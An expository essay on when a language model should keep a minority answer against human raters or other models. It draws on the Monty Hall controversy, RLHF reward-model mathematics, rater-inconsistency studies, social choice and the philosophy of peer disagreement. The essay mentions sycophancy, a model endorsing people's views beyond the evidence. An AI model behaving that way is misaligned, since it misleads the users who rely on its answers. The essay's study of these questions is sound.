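# When an AI should hold a minority judgement against human raters and other models

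## The question, and how raters' judgements reach a model

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learn to predict text from a large body of writing. Raters, who are people or other models standing in for them, then score or compare a model's answers, and developers use these judgements to adjust the model. Once in use, a model may also be shown other models' answers, since some systems put one question to several models and look for agreement. Pooling judges in this way usually helps, because the others can outvote one judge's mistake. But when most of the judges are wrong and the model is right, they push the model towards the error. A minority judgement is an answer that one judge holds while most of the others hold a different one. Deciding when a model should keep such a judgement draws on the philosophical literature on disagreement between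 equals, the mathematics of voting, and experiments.

### The Monty Hall letters

In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's puzzle, now known as the Monty Hall problem, in her column in the American magazine Parade. A game show contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant answered that the contestant should switch, because the remaining door hides the car two times in three.

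*Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reported that vos Savant had received, by her own estimate, about 10,000 letters, most of them against her, and that nearly 1,000 of the critical ones were signed by people with PhDs. *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host* (Weiner) reproduces the column in which she said that 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities disagreed with her. Letters are a skewed sample, since a reader who agrees has little reason to write, but the critics were many and a good number of them taught mathematics. E. Ray Bobo of Georgetown University asked her, "How many irate mathematicians are needed to get you to change your mind?" Robert Sachs of George Mason University gave the reasoning that most of the critics shared, which was that once one door is ruled out, the remaining two are equally likely, so each has a chance of 1/2.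 *Nation's Mathematicians Guilty of Innumeracy* (Posner, 1991) recounts that the letters continued even after vos Savant printed a table of every possible case.

She was right. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, and would have opened door 3 only half the time. The two cases were equally likely at the start, so door 2 is now twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the contestant's credence in door 2 should be 2/3. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the odds for door 2 are 2/3 divided by 1/3, or two to one. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the credence again, 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

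The answer of 2/3 depends on the host's rule. According to *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, it assumes that the car is equally likely to be behind any door, that the host must always reveal a goat behind an unchosen door, and that he picks evenly when he has two such doors to choose from. The usual wording leaves these assumptions out. If the host opens one of the unchosen doors at random and happens to show a goat, the critics' answer of 1/2 is correct. If he offers the switch only to contestants who have already picked the car, switching always loses. Weiner wrote to vos Savant with that objection and supposes that his letter got lost among the thousands she received. She told Tierney that she would not have minded the objection, but that the professors who criticized her had not got as far as raising it.

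Suppose a language model receives the puzzle with the host's rule spelled out, and answers "switch, the chance is 2/3". Five raters compare this with a rival answer, "it makes no difference, the chance is 1/2", and four prefer the rival.

The trouble is unlikely with this puzzle today, because the right answer is famous. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested 16 configurations of models from early 2026 and found almost perfect results on most of the classic probability paradoxes. When they disguised the puzzles, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. In their disguised Monty Hall problem, the contestant wants one particular sheep rather than the car, and the host, who cannot tell the two sheep apart, opens a door to reveal the other one. The contestant should stay, but several models answered "switch", the answer most texts now give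 to the original puzzle.

### From comparisons to a trained model

In preference training, raters compare answers, a second network called a reward model is trained on their comparisons, and the main model is then adjusted to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this method to make OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) still describes the same outline as standard.

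The process starts when a rater compares two or more answers to a prompt and picks the best one. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes later variants in which raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, or ordinary users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Several projects reduced the scale ratings to a plain "A" or "B" before training.

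A rater's choice shows only that they preferred one answer to the others they were given, and all the answers may be wrong. Raters may also reward a confident answer that is mistaken, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The instructions they receive also affect their choices. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, and asked raters to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

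OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but to save money, a single contractor labelled most of the comparisons, so the disagreement mostly went unrecorded. In the running example, one rater drawn at random from the five would back the wrong answer with probability 4/5, and nobody would learn that another rater might have objected. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers who collect several labels take a majority vote and discard the rest as noise. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, three to five raters judged each pair, and NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most with one another. Either procedure would turn a four-to-one split into a unanimous verdict.

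There is a decent case for doing this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common of three labels raised raters' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers could share a mistake with the raters, but on ordinary material the increase suggests that voting removes some carelessness.

The next step is to fit the reward model, which assigns every answer a single number, its score. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

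P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. The difference in scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater prefers A.

Let A be "switch" and B be "it makes no difference". Fitting means choosing the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If p is the predicted probability that B wins, four votes for B and one for A give a total penalty of −4 log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 4/5. The fit reproduces the observed win rate, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the step in general this way. The odds for B are 4, so B, the wrong answer, scores higher than A by log 4, about 1.39. If the developers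 take a majority vote first, every label favours B. The penalty then keeps falling as p approaches 1, so B's lead grows until some other part of the training limits it.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that methods of this kind treat raters' choices as noisy reports of one true scale of reward. That assumption is doubtful for questions of taste. The three doors problem does have a true answer, but the votes do not scatter around it, because Sachs's reasoning leads most people to the same mistake. The fit turns that shared mistake into a higher score, just as it would a shared liking for clear prose. Adding more raters does not fix this by itself. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many evaluators does not produce a neutral "human preference",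 because the score depends on the rule for combining them.

With more than two answers, that rule amounts to ranking answers by their Borda score, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to another one drawn from the pool. Halpern and colleagues prove that the fitted scores produce this ranking under ideal conditions. The Borda score favours answers that few people object to. For example, if all five raters rank a vague third answer, "it depends", second, it scores 1/2, while the correct answer scores 1/5.

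In theory, the size of the lead reflects how much raters disagreed. Four votes in five give a lead of 1.39, and 99 in 100 would give 4.6. In practice, the lead seems to reflect disagreement only weakly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary single-score reward models gave similar rewards whether raters had agreed or split, and were slightly worse than chance at identifying the divisive cases. Reward models that predicted a spread as well as an average did much better.

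Finally, the developers train the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score), where a larger β gives the score more influence. If the model initially answers "switch" 60% of the time and "it makes no difference" 40% of the time, the odds of the correct answer are 1.5. With β = 1, a score deficit of log 4 divides those odds by 4, leaving 0.375, or a probability of about 27%. With β = 2, the divisor is 16 and the probability falls to about 9%, even though nothing in the procedure has shown the model an argument for 1/2.

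A reward model generalises across tens of thousands of prompts, so one bad comparison has little effect, but harm comes when raters repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. Lambert describes how, in mathematics, developers can often skip the raters' opinion and mark answers automatically against a key. He adds that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is not public. Preference training can make a model more truthful overall. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as its predecessor GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

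### What it means for a model to hold a judgement

To say that a model "holds" the judgement that one should switch can mean three different things.

Holding a judgement can refer to what the model says on a given occasion. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) measured confidence by whether a model kept its answer when they asked it to reconsider, and by the confidence score it reported. Both measures concern what the model says, but they can give different results, since a model may report 90% confidence in an answer and then change it when asked to reconsider.

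It can also refer to the probability that the model gives an answer. A language model produces text by drawing from a probability distribution over possible continuations, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs, and a researcher can estimate the probability of an answer by asking many times. The 60% and 27% above are probabilities of this kind. They are not necessarily credences, because after preference training a low probability for "switch" may reflect what raters rewarded rather than any change in the evidence about the doors.

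It can also refer to what the model's internal states represent, meaning the patterns of numbers inside the network as it computes. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) reports that in two small models these states carried information about whether a chain of reasoning would succeed before the model had finished writing it. It is harder to say whether such a signal counts as a belief. Ouyang and colleagues observed that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its "belief", which they had no way to read, so they measured truthfulness instead. The optimisation step targets the probabilities, and therefore what the model says. The internal states may or may not still mark "switch" as the right answer.

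### Two majorities and three questions

The majority judgement of human raters affects a model during training, when optimisation changes the model's parameters. The model never receives the vote count, such as four against one, or any rater's reasons, so it cannot weigh the votes as evidence. That responsibility falls on the developers who collect and pool the votes.

A majority of other models exerts its influence during use, through written answers that the model can read and check. In multi-agent debate, for instance, several models answer, read each other's answers and revise. A model that can check an argument may still be misled by it. Avena and colleagues added a wrong suggestion to their probability problems, worded as the user's own opinion. A wrong answer alone cut accuracy by 11% relative to the original level, and one with a fallacious justification written by the researchers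 cut it by 7%. When the justification came from another model's real mistake, the loss was 34%. Each problem included only one such opinion, so the 34% loss measures the effect of a plausible argument, not of a majority. The majority among models can also share the raters' mistakes, since models that learned from similar raters may repeat them.

The first of three questions is when a majority is good evidence. Four raters against one would be a good guide to whether a summary had left something out, but the same majority was worthless on the three doors. The second is when deferring makes a model less truthful. A model that always gives way will repeat every error its judges share, and one trained to please may slide into sycophancy, endorsing a person's view more than the evidence warrants. The third is what justifies steadfastness, which means keeping one's judgement after learning that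 others disagree. Vos Savant could list every case and invite schools to play the game and count the results. Holding out against the letters could not by itself have justified her, because someone with a mistaken proof can be just as immovable.

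## What a rater's vote is evidence of

Vos Savant's critics were wrong because the host's rule determined the answer, regardless of anyone's opinion. Suppose the five raters instead compare two correct explanations of the puzzle, one chatty and one formal, and four prefer the chatty one. It is hard to see how those four could be mistaken, except perhaps about what they like. A majority can be wrong only if the question has a correct answer, so how much a vote should count depends on what the raters are voting on.

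Plato's *Euthyphro* contains an early version of the problem. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love these actions because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the actions are pious because the gods love them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes how the philosopher Crispin Wright applied this contrast to ordinary qualities. A surface is square whether or not anyone thinks it is, and even a careful observer could get it wrong. But on Wright's account, the judgements of normal observers in good light determine which things are red, though someone who is colour-blind or looking in the dark can still be mistaken.

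### Four kinds of question

On a question of fact, such as whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine, the correct answer does not depend on what raters think, so their votes are evidence of it, much like the testimony of witnesses. The jury theorems, which describe when majorities are reliable, apply only to questions that have a correct answer that does not depend on what the voters think.

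On a question of taste, the raters' votes are part of the answer. If developers want to know which tone users prefer, the answer is simply the users' preferences, and a rater who is also a user supplies one of them. But five raters are only a sample of the users, and their preferences may not match those of users as a whole.

Developers may also give raters a rule to apply, such as "reject any answer that offers financial advice". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, and anyone who lets one in has misapplied the rule. The wording doesn't settle whether roller skates or a toy car count, so whoever applies the rule is in effect choosing. Similarly, four raters who pass an answer recommending a particular share have made a mistake, but if they pass an explanation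 of how pensions work, they may have decided an open case. Raters have this freedom only in unclear cases. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that Hart denied that applying the law was like a game of "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer decides.

Questions of value concern what matters and how much, for example whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare him distress. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have answers that don't depend on what people think. Votes on them may still matter, because a vote can have authority even when it isn't evidence of what is true.

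### Evidence and authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for preference training with human raters. Raters may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider, and the developers can then overrule any rating they disagree with. Raters may provide evidence, which gives the developers a reason to believe something. Or they may have authority, which gives the developers a reason to act on the ratings even if they disagree. Similarly, a committee member who loses a vote on a budget has a reason to carry it out even if she still thinks it is unwise.

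Being hired does not give raters this authority, but Coyne thinks a group of them could acquire it if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the developers had consented to their having it. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT do not fit that description. The company tended to turn away candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, and the researchers described their aim as aligning the model to their own preferences. A majority of contractors chosen this way therefore has no democratic standing on a politically controversial question.

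A fair procedure doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, and distinguishes the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that preference training doesn't sufficiently justify or legitimize a model's answers on controversial moral questions, according to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), MINT's summary of their article.

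How developers should choose raters and use their votes depends on the raters' role. If the raters are there to provide evidence about medicine, they should know medicine, and agreement among them is a good sign that they are right. If they are there to represent the public, removing those who disagree makes the group less representative. If developers have left borderline cases of a rule to the raters, a majority vote is a reasonable way to decide them.

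### Votes that mix several questions

A single comparison often combines several of these questions. Suppose four raters prefer a clear explanation of the Monty Hall problem, which wrongly puts the chance of winning by switching at 1/2, to a clumsy one that correctly reaches 2/3. Their votes are decent evidence that people find the first explanation easier to follow, which is partly a matter of taste, but much weaker evidence that it is correct, since the raters may not have checked. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read the answers they compare, found that they tend to skip the later part of a response, where the conclusion usually comes. Raters who read less did not disagree more, so agreement among raters would not show whether they had skipped it. Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately, and notes that even "helpfulness" breaks down into correctness,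 coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate ratings would let developers use the votes on clarity and check the arithmetic some other way.

Fact and value are harder to separate in harm labels. Whether a set of instructions would help someone sabotage a reactor is a question of fact, but how much risk is too much is a question of value, and the developers may have written a policy that settles some cases by rule. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined a dataset in which raters labelled social media posts as hateful, offensive or neither, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. On posts where raters split between "hateful" and "offensive", those who chose different labels overlapped in the words they highlighted about as much as those who chose the same label (an average of 0.586 against 0.568 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that was not statistically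 significant). Some pairs highlighted identical words and still chose different labels. This suggests that they noticed the same things but drew the line between the two labels in different places. Some may still have misread a post, since two people can highlight the same word when only one of them sees that it is ironic.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

All this assumes a settled judgement behind each vote. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the usual case for pooling labels also relies on stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raters are that stable, using two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored models' responses, and PluriHarms, in which people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The study compared the scores one person gave to two identical or very similar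 items, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

One rater gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which the two items were identical. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14, depending on what stood out at the time. They attributed four cases to measurement faults, such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

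To see whether this inconsistency affects majorities, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio. It compares how much a person's scores vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts that person rated. On average, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about half that amount, although the abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering. They then simulated panels of five, calling a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix counts 17 flips with panels drawn only from the consistent half and 11 with panels drawn only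 from the inconsistent half. Restricting panels to either half flipped some labels, so part of the instability probably comes from prompts that were close calls.

It is less clear that the filtered labels are better. Prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who separates requests for safety advice from requests for a method will give more varied scores than one who marks everything about self-harm as dangerous. The ratio could penalise the more discerning rater, which might also explain why "consistent" raters are stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Whether filtering is fair depends on the raters' role. Dropping unreliable raters is sensible if they are there to provide evidence about harm, but if they are there to represent the public, the same filter removes many of its more permissive members.

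### Whether moral majorities are evidence

Suppose the model argues that the doctor must not lie to the dying patient, but four in five raters prefer an answer that says the doctor may. A moral realist believes that one of these answers is correct whatever people think. The votes are then evidence in the same way as votes about a dose, as long as raters are right more often than not and do not all share the same bias. In the raters' favour, Coyne cites the view that people exposed to a harm often recognise it when outsiders do not, so a diverse panel may know more than any of its members. He also mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives with juries, whose verdicts we have reason to accept both because they tend to be right and because jurors are chosen at random.

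A realist will find it hard to work out how strong this evidence is. Developers can check raters' answers about doses against a reference book, but morality has no agreed answer key, so they can only compare raters' moral judgements with other moral judgements. Majorities have endorsed discrimination, which is a reason for caution.

Anti-realists deny that there is a fact for the votes to track. According to expressivism, one version of anti-realism, moral sentences express attitudes and do not depict facts. Wright (1995) describes this view in *Truth in Ethics* and finds it unlikely. If expressivism is right, a four-to-one vote shows which attitude is more common among the raters, and the model has not missed anything. An expressivist can still criticise the majority for relying on a false belief, such as that patients never find out, or for inconsistency, such as condemning the same lie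 when a relative tells it. Past discriminatory majorities are open to this kind of criticism too, since *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* describes their norms as failing on their own moral terms. Wright's own position is more complicated, as he classes moral values with neither shapes nor colours.

For the realist, a rater's vote is evidence of uncertain strength, and for the expressivist it is not evidence of a moral fact at all, so it does not refute the model's judgement on either view. There may still be a political reason to give the vote weight. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement makes it rational to be uncertain about which norms an AI should follow. Without a theory to justify the choice of norms, whoever builds them into the AI may gain illegitimate authority over everyone else.

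### Pooling votes is a choice

When raters really do differ, developers have to choose how to combine their preferences, whether or not they notice that they are choosing. Conitzer and colleagues argue that this makes preference training a problem for social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They give an example in which 23 voters rank three alternatives:

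| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest win, A's over B, so B comes first.

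Standard reward fitting behaves like the Borda count. If the developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict, answers instead rank by how many head-to-head contests they win, as Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey. In this example, all three answers would tie with one win each.

On a question of fact, developers could compare rules for combining votes by checking which one picks the true answer most often. They have no such check for tastes or contested values, so choosing a rule means deciding whose preferences count and how much. Conitzer and colleagues raise the possibility of giving experienced raters more weight, which makes sense for facts but conflicts with the democratic norm of treating voters equally. Raters may also vote tactically, and a tactical score is poor evidence even of what the rater likes. Someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10,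 and expects two others to give it 6, can report 0 and pull the average down from 5 to 4, though the median would stay at 6.

An alternative is to keep the disagreement instead of resolving it. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with an ensemble, a small set of reward models with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of raters who prefer it. They measure the error as the average of

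(weight preferring the first answer − share of raters preferring it)²

Suppose four raters in five prefer the chatty explanation. A single reward model that ranks it higher gives that preference a weight of 1 when its share is 0.8, for a squared error of 0.04. Two models can reduce the error to zero if the one that ranks the chatty explanation higher has a weight of 0.8 and the one that ranks the other explanation higher has a weight of 0.2. In the 23-voter example, the three majorities form a cycle, so no single set of scores can match even the direction of all three. Five reward models, one for each row of the table, would match every share exactly.

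The number of reward models an ensemble needs for an error of at most ε provably grows no faster than 1/ε, and developers can remove extreme models without losing much calibration. In practice, the models are trained one at a time, each fitted to the error left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward model could reach. However, this comparison is based only on which answer a model ranks higher, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also express an 80% preference through the size of the gap between two scores. The ensemble's advantage is that developers can use each reward model to train a separate version of the language model, so the minority preference survives optimisation. A system could show users every version's answer, let them choose a version, or pick one at random according to the reward models' weights in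 the ensemble.

Preserving raters' different answers is an attractive idea for questions of tone. But on the Monty Hall problem it would preserve their mistake along with the correct answer, and a system that picked one of their answers at random would tell four users in five that the chance of winning by switching is 1/2.

### When "the raters are mistaken" makes sense

The amount of disagreement among raters does not show whether any of them is mistaken. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes earlier work in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, so it could not all be noise. Readers also kept disagreeing about the question in vos Savant's column, even though it had a correct answer.

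Wright's stricter condition for factual subjects, cognitive command, requires that any disagreement result from a fault on somebody's part. Piazza (2005), in *Trivializing Cognitive Command*, objects that every subject meets this condition. People who understand a sentence and disagree about it also disagree about whether the evidence supports it, so at least one of them has misjudged the evidence. If Piazza is right, a critic of the raters should be able to say what the mistake is, not just that somebody must have made one.

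The first step in applying the test is to check that the raters were answering the same question. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes raters' errors from ambiguity, subjectivity, and items with too little information to label. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, raters reviewed their own disagreements. Before the review, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and treated different answers as agreement when they accepted them as equally right, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question.

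If a disagreement remains, the AI should ask what, other than a vote count or the minority's own verdict, would show that the majority was wrong. For the three doors, a list of the possible cases would show this. For a plain breach of a rule, the rule's wording would, though in a borderline case there may be nothing to point to. For the chatty explanation, a critic could show at most that the raters had misreported their own preferences or were unlike the users. For the doctor's lie, evidence that dying patients usually find out would show that the four raters had relied on a false belief. A critic who accepts all the raters' factual beliefs, finds no inconsistency in their views, and says only that honesty matters more than comfort has so far just added another vote.

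## What disagreement with an equal requires

One more vote can still be worth something if the voter knows the subject. Its worth is easiest to work out when only two people disagree and neither is the better judge. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, meaning they have equally good evidence and skill on the question. Two doctors may be peers about rashes but not about fractures, and two people who know nothing about medicine are probably peers about both.

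Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, describe a stricter sense of "peer", common in the literature, in which peers share all their evidence. They accept that this rarely, if ever, happens in real life. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) says that one person counts another as a peer about a claim if she thinks they would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed about it. This definition doesn't require shared evidence, so people with very different knowledge and methods can be peers, which makes it more useful for comparing a language model with its raters.

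### The restaurant bill

The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends finish a meal, agree on a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them, Ann and Ben, work out the share in their heads. Ann gets $43 and Ben gets $45. They have done this many times and usually agreed, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and both feel about as sure as usual. Christensen thinks Ann should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45, probably until she considers the two answers about equally likely.

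Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose Ann and Ben each get nine bills in ten right and their mistakes are independent. Ann alone is right on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of bills, Ben alone is right on another 9%, and both are wrong on 1%. If they never give the same wrong answer, they disagree on 19% of bills. When they disagree, Ann's chance of being right falls from 90% to 9/19, or about 47%. Ben's chance is the same, and there is about a 5% chance that both are wrong.

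Christensen compares disagreement with an equal to two watches of the same make, both reliable so far, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. Wearing one of the watches is no reason to think it more likely to be right.

### The argument for equal weight

Conciliationism is the view that someone who learns that a peer disagrees should move towards the peer's opinion. Elga defends a strong version, the equal weight view, on which Ann should give Ben's judgement as much weight as her own.

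The first premise is that Ann and Ben are equally reliable at this kind of sum. The second is the Independence principle, which Christensen defends in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Under this principle, Ann must not rely on the reasoning behind her own answer when she assesses how far to trust Ben's. She can't argue that Ben must have slipped because the share is $43. The third is that there is no other relevant difference between them, such as Ben having had three glasses of wine to her one. It follows that Ann should think she is as likely as Ben to have made the mistake.

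Most of the controversy is about the Independence principle. Christensen argues that without some such rule, a non-expert could dismiss any number of experts on the ground that they had reached the wrong conclusion. An opponent might reply that once Ann has done the sum, she has a convincing piece of reasoning that she lacked before. But suppose someone had asked her before the meal which of them would be mistaken if they got different answers. She would have said that either was equally likely to be, and she already knew that her own reasoning would seem convincing to her. Christensen concludes that finding it convincing now gives her no new reason to favour herself.

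Elga also argues from repeated disagreements. Suppose Ann could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right whenever she and Ben disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times and would be almost certain that she was better at sums than Ben, even though she had only compared his answers with hers and never used a calculator. Elga thinks it absurd that she could learn this just by comparing answers, even if she is better.

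The bill has one right answer, but evidence may not always support exactly one credence. Christensen imagines two doctors with the same patient and two theories of the illness, one simpler and the other a better fit to the data. One doctor gives the simpler theory a credence of 0.65 and the other 0.35, because they weigh simplicity differently. If both credences were equally reasonable, perhaps neither doctor would have to change theirs. Christensen finds this hard to accept when the first doctor's theory calls for an excruciating treatment. She would be ordering it while admitting that the evidence supported her colleague's view just as well.

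Kelly (2011) argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view depends on there being exactly one reasonable credence for any body of evidence, a claim he doubts. Justin (2025) says in *More Hope for Conciliationism* that a conciliationist needs only the weaker claim that at most one credence is the most accurate given the evidence.

### An answer larger than the bill

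Now suppose Ben says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen, Elga and Kelly all agree that Ann can more or less ignore him. This seems to pose a problem for the Independence principle, since her obvious reason for ignoring him is that $450 can't be right.

Ann's high confidence doesn't by itself explain why she can ignore Ben. In another of Christensen's examples, a million-ticket lottery prints three numbers on each ticket, and their sum is the ticket's entry. Ann adds up the numbers on Ben's ticket, finds that it has lost, and is more than 99.9999% confident of that. Ben then adds them up and says he has won. Suppose each of them gets one sum in a hundred wrong, and a wrong sum is equally likely to land on any entry. The chance that a ticket wins is one in a million, and so is the chance that a wrong sum lands on the winning entry. These cancel out, so if Ben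 isn't joking, the chance that he has won is about 1/2.

Christensen's explanation is that comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that Ben evidently didn't make that comparison. Ann can know this without relying on her own answer. Elga asks instead what Ann would have said before the meal. She would have thought them equally likely to be wrong in an ordinary disagreement, but she would have trusted her own answer if Ben's struck her as insane. But if Ben finds her answer equally insane, and each of them has had to back down in half of their past disagreements of this kind, Elga thinks she should give the two answers equal weight.

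The hardest version for conciliationists is one in which Ann uses pencil and paper, checks her work repeatedly with a calculator, and gets $43 every time, while Ben appears to do the same and announces $45. Many people think Ann should barely lower her confidence in her answer. Christensen agrees, because two sober, honest people who check this carefully almost never disagree, so something strange must have happened. Ben may be joking, lying or drugged, and Ann can rule out most such explanations for herself but not for Ben. Christensen borrows a term from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey and calls what Ann knows about herself "personal information". It is of little use in the original case, where the likely explanation is an ordinary slip, which she can't rule out for either of them.

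Vos Savant could also have appealed to method. Listing every case solves a probability puzzle more reliably than judging at a glance that two closed doors are equally likely, and one can know that before seeing the result. But a critic who had also listed the cases and reached a different answer would have been harder to dismiss.

### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly objects that the equal weight view discards evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same evidence about a claim, and it supports a credence of 0.2. Ann gives the claim 0.2 and Ben gives it 0.8. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly also describes two people who misread evidence that supports 0.3, arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, and settle on 0.8. It would be odd if learning each other's credences were enough to make their confidence reasonable.

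On the right-reasons view, Ann should stay at 0.2 because she read the evidence correctly, and Ben should move to 0.2 too. Kelly defended a view of this kind in 2005. Michael Titelbaum's 2015 defence starts from the principle that a mistake about what rationality requires is a failure of rationality. If the evidence required 0.2, Ben's disagreement could not make it rational for Ann to believe that the evidence required something else.

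The view is hard to apply, because Ben also thinks he has read the evidence correctly. Kelly rejects its strict form in his later paper, using the example of a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. She correctly recognises that her proof is sound, but her colleagues examine it one after another, without conferring, and all reject it. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain. If she could completely ignore the first colleague's opinion, she could ignore the second's for the same reason, and so on through the department, so even the first opinion must count for something.

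Kelly calls his alternative the total evidence view. Ann's belief should depend on both the original evidence and the fact that she and Ben read it differently. Her credence should fall between 0.2 and 0.5, but he gives no formula. A genuine proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts, but many independent doubters can outweigh it.

Christensen replies that conciliationism only covers how people should respond to a disagreement, not whether the rest of their reasoning was sound. Ben is not fully reasonable at 0.5, because he misread the evidence in the first place. Ann also can't treat her opinion and Ben's as cancelling out. An onlooker could treat them as two opposing signs, and should end up below 0.5. But Ann can't use her own opinion to check her reasoning, since noticing that she got $43 gives her no further reason to think $43 is right. She has only the original evidence and one peer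 who disagrees.

This explains why Ann and Ben are not equally reasonable at 0.5, but it still requires Ann to move to 0.5 even when she was right. A conciliationist can let her keep more of her confidence only if an independent assessment reveals something in her favour, such as a more reliable method.

David Enoch rejects the comparison with watches. As Justin explains, Enoch thinks that people can't view themselves as just one more instrument, because they always have to start from their own beliefs. Ann has to compare Ben's belief with the facts as she sees them, so she may count the disagreement as a mistake by Ben. Still, Enoch thinks she should become less confident in her answer and in both their abilities, though more so in Ben's. Justin objects that this counts the disagreement twice, once as a sign that Ann may be wrong and once as a sign that Ben is.

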